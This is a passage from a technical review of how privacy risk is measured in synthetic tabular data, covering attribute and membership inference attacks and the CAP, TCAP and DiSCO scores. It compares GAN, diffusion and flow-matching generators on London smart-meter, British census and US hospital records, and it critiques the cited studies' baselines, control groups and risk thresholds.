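### A hidden attribute that arithmetic gives away

Models trained on real rows predict average consumption almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.986 or more in every mixed release, because all the features come from the same meter. One feature is the ratio of peak to mean, so anyone who also knows the household's peak can divide it by that ratio to get the mean. Ridge regression, which can only add up weighted features, comes close, with an R² of 0.982 from the diffusion release.

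It is hard to imagine a real attacker who knows a household's peak-to-mean ratio, evening share and weekend pattern but not its average consumption. Someone would normally need the household's meter readings to know these, and the average can be calculated from the same readings. Catarino and colleagues describe the secret as "a fine-grained load profile", but the attack recovers a single number.

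Chai and colleagues used the same London data but decided against an attribute attack because they found no sensitive attribute, such as income or religion, attached to the readings. But Piggott notes that the public file gives each household's Acorn group, a commercial classification of consumers by neighbourhood, and the Imperial College entry lists survey answers alongside the readings. Guessing either from a household's daily pattern would be a more realistic test.

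The experiment also has no control group. A formula that links average consumption to the other features works for any London household, so the diffusion release could score 0.98 through population inference alone.

Catarino and colleagues do not report whether they kept the test households out of the generators' training data. Memorization of those households could have helped the attack only if the generators trained on them, and even then the results do not separate its effect from the formula's. Holding back half of the 1,117 households as a control group would have shown whether memorization helped.

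Catarino and colleagues give the attacker unrealistic help by choosing the regression model with the lowest error on real households. Measuring that error requires the true answers, and an attacker who had them would not need the attack. The researchers intend the result as an upper bound on what a resourceful attacker could do, and it is reasonable as a worst case among five models. The choice also strengthens the result for CTGAN, because the attacker learned nothing even with this help.

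### Classification scores from inside each table

Synthetic data can protect privacy simply by containing no useful information, so CTGAN's result is good news only if its data were still useful. The paper appears to show that they were. Classifiers that predict the "responsive" label reached a macro-F1 of 82.5% on CTGAN's fully synthetic data and 88.2% on the diffusion data, against 67.5% on the real data. (Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class and averages the two classes equally.) However, a classifier is very unlikely to learn more about the 1,117 households from synthetic versions of their data than from the real data.

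The procedure suggests a simpler explanation. Catarino and colleagues' algorithm splits one table into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. They report the scores "on each dataset". If they ran the procedure as written, they tested classifiers trained on synthetic rows on other synthetic rows. In that case, the 88.2% means that labels in the diffusion table are easy to predict from the features in the same rows, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier would do on a real household.

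The diffusion model probably produces labels that are easy to predict, because it sets each one by checking whether the network's class output passes a threshold, and another classifier can learn that rule. Gaussian noise may have scored higher because, in its mixed release, a household can land in the training part while its noisy copy lands in the test part. The nearest-neighbours classifier, which relies on similar rows, rose from 62.1% on the real data to 75.7% on this release.

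Chai and colleagues describe the usual test, "train on synthetic, test on real". One model is trained on real records and another on synthetic ones, and both are tested on real records that neither has seen. The model trained on synthetic data normally does worse. Hyeong, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test in *An Empirical Study on the Membership Inference Attack against Tabular Data Synthesis*. On a US census table, classifiers had a macro-F1 of 0.778 after training on resampled real records and 0.562 after training on CTGAN's output.

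Without such a test, the London study cannot show that CTGAN combines privacy with utility. The attack is the closest thing to one, since it trains on synthetic rows and tests on real households, and CTGAN failed it completely. A researcher who used CTGAN's synthetic data to study how average consumption depends on evening use or weekend habits would have learned as little as the attacker did.

CTGAN nonetheless did well on the paper's measures of fidelity, which compare the synthetic and real distributions. Its fully synthetic release had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.44 from the real data, against 1.44 for diffusion and 6.12 for WGAN-GP, where 0 means identical distributions. These measures could easily miss a broken relationship between columns. To estimate each distribution, the researchers smoothed the data with a bandwidth of about 0.78 standard deviations in every column, which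 is wide enough to blur a precise relationship. They also compared means, skewness and kurtosis, but these describe one column at a time, so a table can match on all of them and still combine the values incorrectly.

CTGAN's short training may be part of the cause. It trains in batches of 500, so each pass over the 1,117 households gives it just over two batches, or roughly 700 over 300 passes. The diffusion model trains in batches of 32 and gets about 1,750 batches over 50 passes. Catarino and colleagues did not vary the length of training, so this explanation remains a guess.

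### Rankings that the results do not support

In their discussion, Catarino and colleagues write that WGAN-GP variants "suffer the highest leak", and their conclusion calls WGAN-GP the weakest generator for both utility and privacy. Their results contradict the privacy claim. WGAN-GP's fully synthetic release scored 0.62, far below diffusion (0.98) and Gaussian noise (1.0), and only CTGAN scored lower.

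They cite Hyeong and colleagues in support of this ranking. That study covers CTGAN, TVAE, TableGAN and OCT-GAN (a GAN built on differential equations), but no plain WGAN-GP. The closest match is CTGAN, which uses the WGAN-GP loss and ranks as the safest in the London study. Hyeong and colleagues also tested only membership inference. For each generator on each of four datasets, they compared output quality with attack success. The correlation was positive in all sixteen cases, ranging from 0.65 to almost 1, so better synthetic data exposed the training records more. This is a reason to be suspicious when a generator looks both safest and nearly the most useful.

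Catarino and colleagues cite *Privacy Re-identification Attacks on Tabular GANs* (Alshantti, Rasheed and Westad, 2024) to support CTGAN's "superior robustness". That paper compares CTGAN with two other GANs, using attacks that try to recover whole records, and concludes that none of the three is particularly more robust than the others. It does not include WGAN-GP or a diffusion model. The London study's evidence for CTGAN comes from one attribute in one table.

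### Membership inference on the same releases

The paper's other privacy test gives the generators nearly the same score. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member of the training data above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. All eight releases, fully synthetic and mixed, scored between 0.61 and 0.64, and the original data scored 0.65.

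So the attack barely works even on the real table, and its ceiling of 0.65 leaves little room to show differences. Its results also contradict the reconstruction scores. Fully synthetic Gaussian noise, in which every row is a slightly altered copy of a real household, had the lowest AUC but the highest PRS.

One reason is that the attack targets a classifier trained on the release, not the release itself. The attacker checks how confident the classifier is about a row, since classifiers tend to be more confident about rows they were trained on. Catarino and colleagues do not say whether these rows are real households or synthetic ones. If they are synthetic, the AUC measures how closely the classifier fits synthetic households and has no bearing on anyone's privacy.

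Catarino and colleagues say the result matches the near-random leakage that earlier work found for diffusion models, but the paper they cite, *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), mainly found the opposite. An older attack designed for image generators was close to random on TabDDPM, so Wu and colleagues built a better one. It adds many different samples of noise to a record, measures how well the model removes each, and trains a small network to recognise the pattern of errors typical of training records. With access to the model, this attack reached an AUC of 0.79.

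They also entered a competition track in which attackers saw synthetic data but not the model, and could practise on 30 other synthetic tables with known training records. The attack identified 25% of members while wrongly flagging 10% of non-members. Guessing at that error rate would have identified 10% of members. The competition's overview, *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026), concludes that synthetic data do not guarantee privacy by default.

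A weak result from one attack is therefore poor evidence that a generator is safe, and generators that look equally safe under one attack may differ under another. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) tested a range of attacks against nine generators on 57 datasets and found that no attack was consistently the best.

### Planted outliers in the London data

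Chai and colleagues looked for memorization in the same London data and did use a control group. They split the households at random into two parts, fitted a generator called Faraday to the daily profiles of one part, and held back the other as the control. The Centre for Net Zero, a research unit founded by the energy supplier Octopus, developed Faraday, which combines a variational autoencoder with a Gaussian mixture model.

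The standard tests found no sign of a privacy leak. Synthetic profiles were no closer to the training households than to the held-back ones, and a membership attack was right about half the time, the same as guessing. Chai and colleagues warn that such results can give a false sense of security. The two groups of households were so alike that an attack could hardly tell them apart, and the distance test is least sensitive to unusual households, the ones a generator is most likely to memorize.

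So they added 100 impossible households to the training data, each using around 6 kWh every half hour, twenty times the average. They counted an outlier as reconstructed if any synthetic profile came within a set distance of it. With that distance set to 0.3 times the outlier's size, a generator trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 reconstructed none of them. A generator trained with a small penalty on large weights, an ordinary safeguard against overfitting, reconstructed virtually all of them. Setting ε to 8 gave little more protection than using no differential privacy.

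However, the planted households resemble one another, which limits what the test can show about individuals. A single synthetic profile with a constant 6 kWh would fall within the 0.3 threshold of nearly all 100, so a generator could fail the test by learning that the group exists, without memorizing any member. Planting one outlier at a time, each with a different shape, would test whether a generator memorizes a particular household.

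## British census data and scores that count matching records

Statistics offices often measure risk by scoring the lookup attack, which needs no trained model. *Statistical properties and privacy guarantees of an original distance-based fully synthetic data* (2023) traces this approach to Mark Elliot, who introduced it in 2014. He called it "empirical differential privacy", but it offers no formal guarantee. Taub, Elliot and colleagues explored it in *Differential Correct Attribution Probability for Synthetic Data* (2018) under its current name, correct attribution probability (CAP), or DCAP when "differential" is added.

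### CAP and TCAP on a small table

The table below lists the eight synthetic patients from the earlier hospital example beside eight "real" patients, who are also invented. Each row is a combination of known attributes, and the entries show who has diabetes.

| Age, sex, district | Real patients | Synthetic patients |
|---|---|---|
| 30s, F, North | no, yes | no |
| 30s, M, North | no | no |
| 30s, F, South | none | no |
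| 50s, M, North | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, no |
| 70s, F, North | yes | none |
| 70s, F, South | none | yes |
| 70s, M, South | yes | yes |

As in the earlier lookup, each real patient's score is the share of matching rows that are right. Of the two women in their 30s, the one without diabetes scores 1 and the other scores 0. The men in their 50s score 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and the other two men score 1 each, for a total of 4.67. The woman in her 70s has no match. The average is 4.67/8 = 0.58 if she counts as zero, as in ZCAP, or 4.67/7 = 0.67 if she is left out.

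CAP rises whenever a release reproduces the links between columns, which researchers want it to do. Raab (2024), in *Privacy risk from synthetic data*, recalls that teams synthesising Scottish census data for a 2016 challenge objected to CAP for this reason. Their objection led to a narrower score, the targeted correct attribution probability (TCAP).

TCAP assumes that the attacker guesses only when all the matching synthetic records agree. Let $K_j$ be the known attributes of synthetic record $j$ and $T_j$ its hidden value. The calculation starts inside the release:

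$$WEAP_j=\frac{\text{synthetic records with } K_j \text{ and } T_j}{\text{synthetic records with } K_j}$$

Only records with a WEAP of exactly 1 stay in. For each of these, the score is the share of matching real people who have the same hidden value:

$$TCAP_j=\frac{\text{real records with } K_j \text{ and } T_j}{\text{real records with } K_j}$$

In the example, the three synthetic men in their 50s do not all have the same diabetes value, so they are excluded, leaving five records. The woman in her 30s from the North matches two real women and has the right diabetes value for one of them, so she scores 1/2. The two remaining men score 1 each. The two women from the South match no real patient, so their scores are undefined. Leaving them out gives a TCAP of 2.5/3 = 0.83, and counting them as zero gives 2.5/5 = 0.50.

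TCAP leaves out some useful guesses. If two of the three synthetic men in their 50s have diabetes, an attacker can guess "yes" for a real man of that age and be right more often than not.

### Four generators on 104,267 census records

In 2021, Little and colleagues used TCAP to compare four generators on a 2% sample of the 1991 British census. They used 12 attributes of the 104,267 people in the West Midlands part of the sample. Each generator produced a table of about the same size, using its default settings. The default for DataSynthesizer, which implements PrivBayes, was a privacy budget of ε = 1.

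The attacker knows that the target is in the sample and wants to learn whether the person has a long-term illness, what type of family they live in, or their housing tenure (for example, whether the household owns or rents its home). The attacker starts with area, age and sex, then adds marital status, ethnic group and economic position one at a time. With three targets and four sets of known attributes, there are twelve attacks on each release.

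The baseline guess is a random draw from the overall distribution of the hidden attribute. If a share $p_t$ of people have value $t$, the draw is right with probability $\sum_t p_t^2$, which averages 0.442 over the three attributes. The third column below rescales each score so that the baseline is 0 and certainty is 1.

| Generator | Average TCAP | Rescaled above baseline | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
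| Synthpop | 0.728 | 0.51 | 0.833 |
| CTGAN | 0.669 | 0.41 | 0.653 |
| DataSynthesizer | 0.644 | 0.36 | 0.686 |
| TableGAN | 0.527 | 0.15 | 0.351 |

Utility is an average of several measures: how closely counts in one and two columns match those in the real data, how much the confidence intervals of regression coefficients from the real and synthetic data overlap, and how hard it is to tell synthetic records from real ones.

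TableGAN was the safest generator, but its data were close to useless. The synthetic West Midlands data included no divorced people and nobody with a higher educational qualification. The columns did not vary enough for Little and colleagues to fit comparable regressions, so they left the confidence intervals out of its utility score. For housing tenure, an attacker using TableGAN's release was right 29% of the time on average, compared with 33% for the random draw. TableGAN left tenure missing for a large share of people, which misled the attacker and would also mislead a researcher.

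Synthpop had both the highest risk and the highest utility. The four generators fall roughly on a straight line when plotted by risk and utility. DataSynthesizer had slightly lower risk and slightly higher utility than CTGAN.

### How the baseline and the known attributes change the score

The four generators look almost equally risky for long-term illness, with every score between 0.89 and 0.95. Most of this apparent success arises because few people have such an illness. The random draw is right 77.4% of the time, which, with two possible values, means that about 87% of people share the more common one. An attacker could therefore be right about 87% of the time by guessing that value for everyone.

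Synthpop averaged 0.916 on this attribute. Rescaled, that score is 0.63 against the random draw but 0.35 against always guessing the most common value. The random draw is a weak baseline because no sensible attacker would guess "ill" for a random 13% of people.

Knowing more about the target can also lower the score. For family type, Synthpop's TCAP fell from 0.809 with three known attributes to 0.709 with six. The likely reason is the rule that all matching records must agree. The three attributes allow 4,032 combinations (21 areas, 96 ages and two sexes), so a typical combination holds about 26 people. If 26 synthetic people with the same combination all live in the same type of family, that probably reflects a real pattern. Six attributes allow about two million combinations, so many synthetic people share theirs with no one else. A single record always agrees with itself, so it satisfies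 the rule even if the generator picked its family type almost at random.

### Comparing a release with a real sample

A rescaled score of 0.4 is hard to judge as high or low without a comparison. *Comparing the Utility and Disclosure Risk of Synthetic Data with Samples* (Little, Elliot and Allmendinger, 2022) provides one by treating random samples of the real records as if they were synthetic releases. Statistics offices already publish such samples, usually with 1% to 10% of the records. The 2022 study used the same people in the West Midlands, 15 attributes and a slightly different utility measure.

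| Generator | Utility | Rescaled TCAP | Real sample with equal utility | Real sample with equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthpop | 0.774 | 0.516 | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| CTGAN | 0.514 | 0.371 | 0.25–0.5% | 2–3% |
| DataSynthesizer, no differential privacy | 0.643 | 0.440 | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| DataSynthesizer, ε = 10 | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.25–0.5% | 5–10% |
| DataSynthesizer, ε = 1 | 0.416 | 0.303 | under 0.1% | 0.1–0.25% |
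| DataSynthesizer, ε = 0.1 | 0.330 | 0.043 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

CTGAN's release was about as useful as the real records of 260 to 520 people, but as risky as those of 2,000 to 3,000. On these numbers, the statistics office would do better to publish a few hundred real records. However, TCAP measures only whether an attacker can infer a hidden value, not the risk that someone recognises a real person in the sample, so it makes real samples look safer than they are.

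Differential privacy with ε = 10 reduced DataSynthesizer's utility considerably but barely reduced its risk. Lowering ε to 0.1 removed nearly all the risk and most of the utility. CTGAN was more useful than DataSynthesizer with ε = 1, the reverse of the 2021 result, so which of the two is more useful depends on the attributes and the utility measure.

The comparison with samples also depends on the country. On Canadian census records, CTGAN again had the utility of a 0.25–0.5% sample, but less risk than a 0.1% sample. Synthpop also did well on these records, with the utility of a 20–30% sample and the risk of a 2–3% sample.

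### DiSCO counts people instead of matches

TCAP measures how often the attacker's confident guesses are right, but not how many people those guesses expose. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2026), in *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data*, prefer a score called DiSCO, short for "disclosive in synthetic, correct in original". It starts from the real people and applies three tests:

1. Does the person's combination of known attributes appear in the release?
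2. Do all the synthetic records with that combination have the same hidden value?
3. Is that value correct for this person?

DiSCO is the percentage of all real people who pass every test. In the small example, seven of the eight patients appear in the release, four of those seven match records that agree, and those records give the right answer for three of the four. DiSCO is therefore 3/8, or 38%. If TCAP also counts real people, it is 3/4, or 75%, because only four patients reach the last test. The same two tables give scores from 38% to 83%, depending only on who is counted and how people with no match are handled.

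Raab and colleagues show the same effect on a Polish survey of 5,000 people, synthesised with Synthpop. The attacker knows sex, age, region and size of town, and wants each person's depression score. In one release, 65% of people had matching records, 34% had matching records that agreed on a depression score, and 9.5% had matching records that agreed on the correct score. TCAP for that release is 9.5/34, or 28%. Across three hidden attributes, TCAP was about three times as high as DiSCO.

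Their main criticism of TCAP is that it hardly changes with the size of the release. When they cut the Polish release from 5,000 records to 250, far fewer people had a match, yet TCAP stayed almost the same. DiSCO fell, as did a version of DCAP that also divides by the number of real people.

DiSCO is therefore the better score for an owner who wants to know how many people a release exposes. TCAP is still useful for judging how much an attacker should trust a match. In the Polish survey, an attacker who believed every confident match would be wrong about 72% of the time, which DiSCO alone does not measure.

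### Common answers and a control group

DiSCO does not subtract a baseline, so common answers can inflate it. In the Polish survey, it reached 52% for whether people intended to work abroad. But 89% of respondents answered "no", and that answer accounted for about 95% of the apparent disclosures. After Raab excluded the "no" answers, DiSCO fell to 2.5%. In the Adult dataset, a table of US census records that researchers often use for testing, excluding "United States" cut DiSCO for native country from about 14% to 0.1%.

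Excluding answers by hand has an advantage over subtracting an average baseline because it leaves a score for people with unusual answers, who may be harmed more if those answers are revealed. *Privacy Protection for Youth Risk Behavior Using Bayesian Data Synthesis* (2022) reports CAP separately for young people who use marijuana. Most had low scores in both the real and the synthetic data, so the attack seldom worked on them, which an average over everyone could not have shown. The drawback is that the data owner has to decide which answers an attacker would already expect.

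These scores separate memorization from population inference only if the owner adds a control group. Raab did this with the Polish survey, fitting Synthpop to 4,000 people and holding back the other 1,000. For the depression score, DiSCO was 9.5% among people in the fitting data and 4.2% in the control group. For income, it was 5.5% and 1.9%. More than half of the correct matches for people in the fitting data therefore depended on Synthpop having used their records. The 4.2% represents only 42 people, but the gap is far larger than chance would explain.

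Little and colleagues had no control group for their census data. Their scores show that Synthpop helped the attacker more than CTGAN did, but not how much of the difference came from memorization.

### Flow matching and diffusion on the same census

Newer generators have since reached higher utility on the West Midlands records. Nasution, Eijkelboom and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis*, compare diffusion with flow matching, another way to turn noise into data. In its simplest form, training takes a real row $x_1$, a sample of random noise $x_0$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and finds a point on the straight line between them:

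$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

The network takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input and learns to predict the direction $x_1-x_0$. Many lines from $x_0$ to $x_1$ pass close to any point, so it learns an average direction. To produce a new row, the generator starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps (100 by default in this study) until $t$ reaches 1.

TabbyFlow applies flow matching to the table itself and predicts probabilities for categorical columns. TabSyn first compresses each row with a variational autoencoder, then runs diffusion on the compressed rows. TabSynFlow replaces the diffusion with flow matching. The flow-matching results below use straight-line paths between noise and data.

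| Generator | UK utility | UK risk | Fiji utility | Fiji risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| TabSyn | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| TabSynFlow | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| TabbyFlow | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

On the UK records, TabbyFlow was the most useful generator, and its risk was about the same as the others'. On the Fijian census, a data owner who compared only risk scores would choose TabDDPM, which had by far the lowest risk but produced the worst table. Its utility of 0.13 shows that it had failed to learn the data.

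These risk scores are similar to Synthpop's 0.51, but they measure something else. The attacker tries to infer tenure and marital status from seven other attributes, which include social class and long-term illness but not age or area. A synthetic record counts as zero if it has no real match or does worse than the baseline. Matching synthetic records no longer all have to agree, but the share that agrees must reach a chosen threshold.

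The baseline is also unclear. Nasution and colleagues describe it as a random guess among real people who share the target's known attributes, but they also write that the score measures risk beyond the overall distribution of the hidden attribute. The numbers help to decide between the two. Suppose a share $p$ of the real people in a group have the value that the attacker guesses. A random draw within the group is right with probability at least $p^2$, so the rescaled score is at most

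$$\frac{p-p^2}{1-p^2}=\frac{p}{1+p}$$

This is always below 1/2 unless everyone in the group has the same value, in which case the formula becomes 0/0. Yet the scores for Fiji are above 0.5, and those for Indonesia are about 0.65. The researchers must therefore have used a different baseline or handled groups with only one value as a special case.

Nasution (2026), in *Understanding Latent Flow Models for Tabular Data Synthesis*, uses the same kind of score to compare these generators with older ones, averaging over five censuses and two other datasets. Nasution warns that a risk of 0.2 means the release closes 20% of the gap between the baseline and certainty for the chosen known and hidden attributes, not that the data have a 20% privacy risk.

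| Generator | Average utility | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| TabSyn | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Flow matching on compressed rows | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Bayesian network | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| TabDDPM | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| CTGAN | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| TVAE | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Robust TVAE | 0.45 | 0.06 |

Risk mostly rises with utility here too. Even within a single trained flow model, stopping generation before $t$ reaches 1 lowers both.

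TabDDPM's average risk of 0.26, which makes it look moderately safe, is misleading. Its risk was 0.50 on the UK census and 0.65 on the Indonesian one, but almost zero on the Canadian and Fijian censuses, where the data it generated were poor.

CTGAN and TVAE have almost equal average utility, but TVAE's risk was about a third higher, at 0.34 against 0.25. Average utility therefore cannot account for all of the difference in risk between generators.

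## Hospital records and five GANs

The census tables had about a dozen columns, but a table of hospital records can have thousands. Most are yes-or-no columns that record whether a patient has ever had a certain diagnosis, procedure or drug. An attacker can guess a thousand hidden diagnoses at once, so the risk score has to combine the results of those guesses.

*A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2022) compared five GANs on records from two US centres. The University of Washington table has 188,743 patients and 2,665 yes/no features. The Vanderbilt University Medical Center table has 2,592 features, eight of them numeric, for 20,499 patients who had tested positive for COVID-19. Most entries in both tables are "no". The median Washington patient has 30 of the 2,662 medical codes.

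*Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data* (Goncalves, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains that yes/no columns are hard to train a GAN on because training needs gradients and categories have none. medGAN avoids this problem by first training an autoencoder on real patient records, then training the GAN to produce compressed records, which are lists of continuous numbers. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decoder turns each list into a value between 0 and 1 for every code, and that medGAN records a "yes" wherever the value exceeds 0.5.

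| Generator | Loss | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| medGAN | Original GAN loss | Yes |
| medBGAN | A loss that steers generated rows towards the discriminator's decision boundary | Yes |
| WGAN | Wasserstein, with weight clipping | Yes |
| DPGAN | As WGAN, with noise added during training | Yes |
| EMR-WGAN | Wasserstein, with a gradient penalty | No |

Yan and colleagues also tested independent sampling, which draws each column separately from its real distribution. This preserves the frequency of every disease but loses all links between diseases.

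GAN training is unstable, so the researchers trained each model five times and kept the three releases whose single-column frequencies were closest to those in the real data. The scores therefore describe each generator's better runs.

### A score for a thousand hidden diagnoses

The attacker knows the target's sex and race, whether the target has each of the 256 most common diagnoses, and, at Vanderbilt, the target's age. The attacker finds the one synthetic patient nearest to the target on these attributes and copies that patient's other diagnoses. The attacker therefore guesses 1,480 hidden diagnoses at Washington, and 1,013 hidden diagnoses plus the numeric measurements at Vanderbilt.

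For each diagnosis, Yan and colleagues calculate an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correctly flagged}}{\text{flagged}+\text{patients with the disease}}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a certain disease.

| Attacker | Flagged | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a release that links the disease to known attributes | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Flags everybody | 1,000 | 100 | 0.18 |
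| Flags 100 people at random | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Flags 20 people at random | 20 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F1 doesn't count correct "no" predictions, which suits records where nearly everyone lacks nearly every disease. But the last four attackers have no information about individual patients, and their F1 scores still range from 0 to 0.18.

The attribute inference risk is a weighted sum of these F1 scores. (For numeric attributes, Yan and colleagues use the share of guesses that come close enough to the true value.) The weights add up to one and are proportional to each attribute's entropy in the real data. For a disease that a share $p$ of patients have, the entropy is

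$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A disease that 10% of patients have counts almost six times as much as one that 1% have. The rarest diagnoses, which are often the most identifying, hardly affect the total.

### Two Wasserstein GANs at opposite ends

EMR-WGAN had the highest average attribute risk at both centres, at most 0.152. It also scored best on seven of the eight utility measures at Washington and five of the eight at Vanderbilt. Independent sampling matched single-column frequencies best.

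WGAN had the lowest attribute risk at Washington, and medGAN had the lowest at Vanderbilt. The riskiest and safest generators at Washington both used a Wasserstein loss, so the loss alone does not determine the risk.

One difference between the two is that only WGAN has an autoencoder. Every synthetic patient in WGAN passes through the decoder, and a rare code will seldom appear in the release if its decoded value seldom exceeds the cut-off. EMR-WGAN's designers removed the autoencoder because they found it hindered training with the Wasserstein loss. Training directly on real records does not by itself produce a high score, since WGAN's decoder trains on real patients and EMR-WGAN's generator network never receives any.

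Both generators use batch normalization, which rescales values across a batch of records. EMR-WGAN's critic adds layer normalization, which rescales values within a single record. EMR-WGAN also replaces weight clipping, which tends to make critics too simple, with the gradient penalty. Any of these changes could help the network learn links between diseases, and learning those links improves the data but helps the attacker. Yan and colleagues did not test the changes one at a time, so their results cannot show which one raised the risk.

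The ranking may also exaggerate the gap. The highest attribute risk across medBGAN and WGAN was also 0.152 to three decimals, so at one centre, at least one of them had almost the same risk as EMR-WGAN.

DPGAN never ranked above WGAN in the overall scores for any of three uses of the data, and Yan and colleagues conclude that differential privacy brought little benefit in their settings. But they set ε to 10,000 to keep the data usable, and that value is too high to limit privacy loss in practice. Their experiment therefore tests the effect of a little noise and provides almost no evidence about differential privacy at useful strengths.

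### Why independent sampling did not score lowest

Independent sampling did not have the lowest attribute risk at either centre, even though it destroys every link that the attacker could use. F1 is probably the reason.

With independent sampling, the nearest synthetic patient's hidden diagnoses are random draws at the right frequencies. For a disease that a share $p$ of patients have, the expected F1 is about $p$. If another generator also loses the links but gives the disease to a share $q$ of patients, the score is about

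$$F_1\approx\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

This is below $p$ whenever $q$ is below $p$, and it is zero if the disease never appears. A generator can therefore beat independent sampling by making diseases too rare.

The results fit this explanation. WGAN reproduced disease frequencies well at Vanderbilt but badly at Washington, where it had the lowest risk. medGAN had the lowest risk at Vanderbilt, where it was among the weaker models at reproducing disease frequencies. However, the frequency measure uses absolute differences, so it does not show whether these generators made diseases too rare or too common.

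In a later benchmark, *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the same thing on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients. They hid 20 diseases, the ten with frequencies closest to one half and the ten with the most unbalanced frequencies. Their attacker also copies the nearest synthetic patient. The last column below gives the change in AUC when a model that predicts high blood pressure trains on synthetic instead of real patients.

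| Release | Attribute risk (F1) | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled real records | 0.952 | +0.007 |
| medGAN | 0.874 | −0.063 |
| CorGAN | 0.838 | −0.078 |
| EHRDiff (diffusion) | 0.737 | −0.178 |
| Independent sampling | 0.622 | −0.287 |
| Plasmode | 0.595 | −0.268 |
| Synthea | 0.571 | −0.149 |

Chen and colleagues say Plasmode's risk is low because it generates one disease at a time, which omits the links between diseases. Independent sampling omits them too, so this cannot explain why Plasmode scored lower than independent sampling. Plasmode and Synthea both got disease frequencies badly wrong, usually too low, while independent sampling got them almost exactly right.

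### Attribute risk and the other privacy scores

Yan and colleagues calculated three other privacy scores, for membership inference, identity disclosure and overfitting. Attribute risk correlated only weakly with all three, while membership and identity risk correlated strongly with each other (0.88). These correlations are rough because they are based on the rankings of only six generators at two centres.

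Membership and identity risk both rise when a synthetic patient closely resembles a real one across the whole record. In the membership attack, the attacker claims that a person was in the training data if some synthetic record lies within a distance of 2, which for yes/no columns means that at most three entries differ. A patient with very few codes can match an almost empty synthetic record, but that patient adds little to attribute risk, because F1 counts only diseases that the patient has or the attacker guesses. Attribute risk depends more on patients with long histories, whose records almost never match within three entries.

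A generator can also learn which diseases occur together without copying any patient's record, and EMR-WGAN probably did mostly this. Its overfitting score, which compares how close synthetic records are to training patients and to held-back ones, was at most 0.020, where 0 means no difference. The attribute attack had no control group because Yan and colleagues attacked only patients in the training data, although they had held back 30% of the patients. The attack's score therefore mixes memorization with population inference.

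The two risks can move in opposite directions. *Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records* (2026) tests a generator that builds each synthetic patient from part of a real record. As that part grew from 20% to 50%, the AUC of a membership attack on one dataset rose from 0.516 to 0.598. Yet on all three datasets, an attacker inferred hidden attributes slightly less well from the synthetic records than from other real records.

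### Thresholds for "low" risk

Yan and colleagues call all their risks low because they fall below 0.333. They get this limit by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into three equal parts, and they mention that some data owners use the same limit for identity disclosure. In identity disclosure, 0.333 is the chance of picking the right person after narrowing a record down to three people, but an F1 score can't be interpreted this way.

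If 1% of patients have a disease, an attacker who flags 1% of patients and is right about a third of them gets an F1 of about 0.33. That is at the edge of "low" risk, although the flagged patients are 33 times as likely as average to have the disease. For a disease that 40% of patients have, flagging 40% of patients at random already gives an F1 of 0.40, which would count as medium risk.

The membership score has the same flaw. EMR-WGAN's highest value was 0.276, well inside the "low" range. But 70% of the people attacked were in the training data, so an attacker who answers "yes" for everyone gets a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82.

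Yan and colleagues also cite a threshold from the original EMR-WGAN study, under which a risk is acceptable if it is no higher than that of medBGAN or WGAN. This threshold only compares generators with each other, and all of them could be unsafe. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed level of acceptable risk for synthetic data.

A threshold also can't be carried over from one study to another. medGAN scored below EMR-WGAN's 0.152 in the 2022 comparison, 0.0011 in *EHRDiff* (2023) and 0.874 in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. That benchmark hid only 20 diseases, and its F1 apparently counts correct "no" answers too. Otherwise independent sampling could hardly have scored 0.622, because even the most common disease in MIMIC-III affects only 47.6% of patients. The clearest example is Synthea, which simulates patients from medical rules and never uses the hospital's records.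 It cannot leak them, but it scored 0.571, far above the 0.333 threshold.

Another common limit is 0.5, for "random guessing". *Benchmarking privacy and utility in synthetic tabular cohorts for Alzheimer's disease research* (Winzell, Arvidsson and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit, and CTGAN and Synthpop exceed it on a cohort called A4. But 30% of participants in A4 test positive for amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, so always guessing "negative" is right 70% of the time.

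### CTGAN and diffusion on three health datasets

The 2022 study tests five GANs, but not CTGAN or any diffusion model. Hernandez, Osorio-Marulanda and colleagues (2025) include both in *Comprehensive evaluation framework for synthetic tabular data in health*. They also use a control group, training each generator on 80% of the records and holding out the other 20%. Their tables have 11 to 13 columns, far fewer than the hospital records, and cover 1,540 leukaemia patients, 38,962 people in a stroke dataset and 70,000 in a heart disease dataset.

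Two of the generators are copulas, which model the distribution of each column separately from the links between columns. The Gaussian copula describes these links with a simple formula, while the nonparametric copula takes them directly from the data. The quality error in the table combines errors in the correlations with the loss in predictive performance when models train on synthetic data, so lower is better. Each cell lists the results for leukaemia, stroke and heart disease, in that order.

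| Generator | Attribute risk | Quality error |
|---|---|---|
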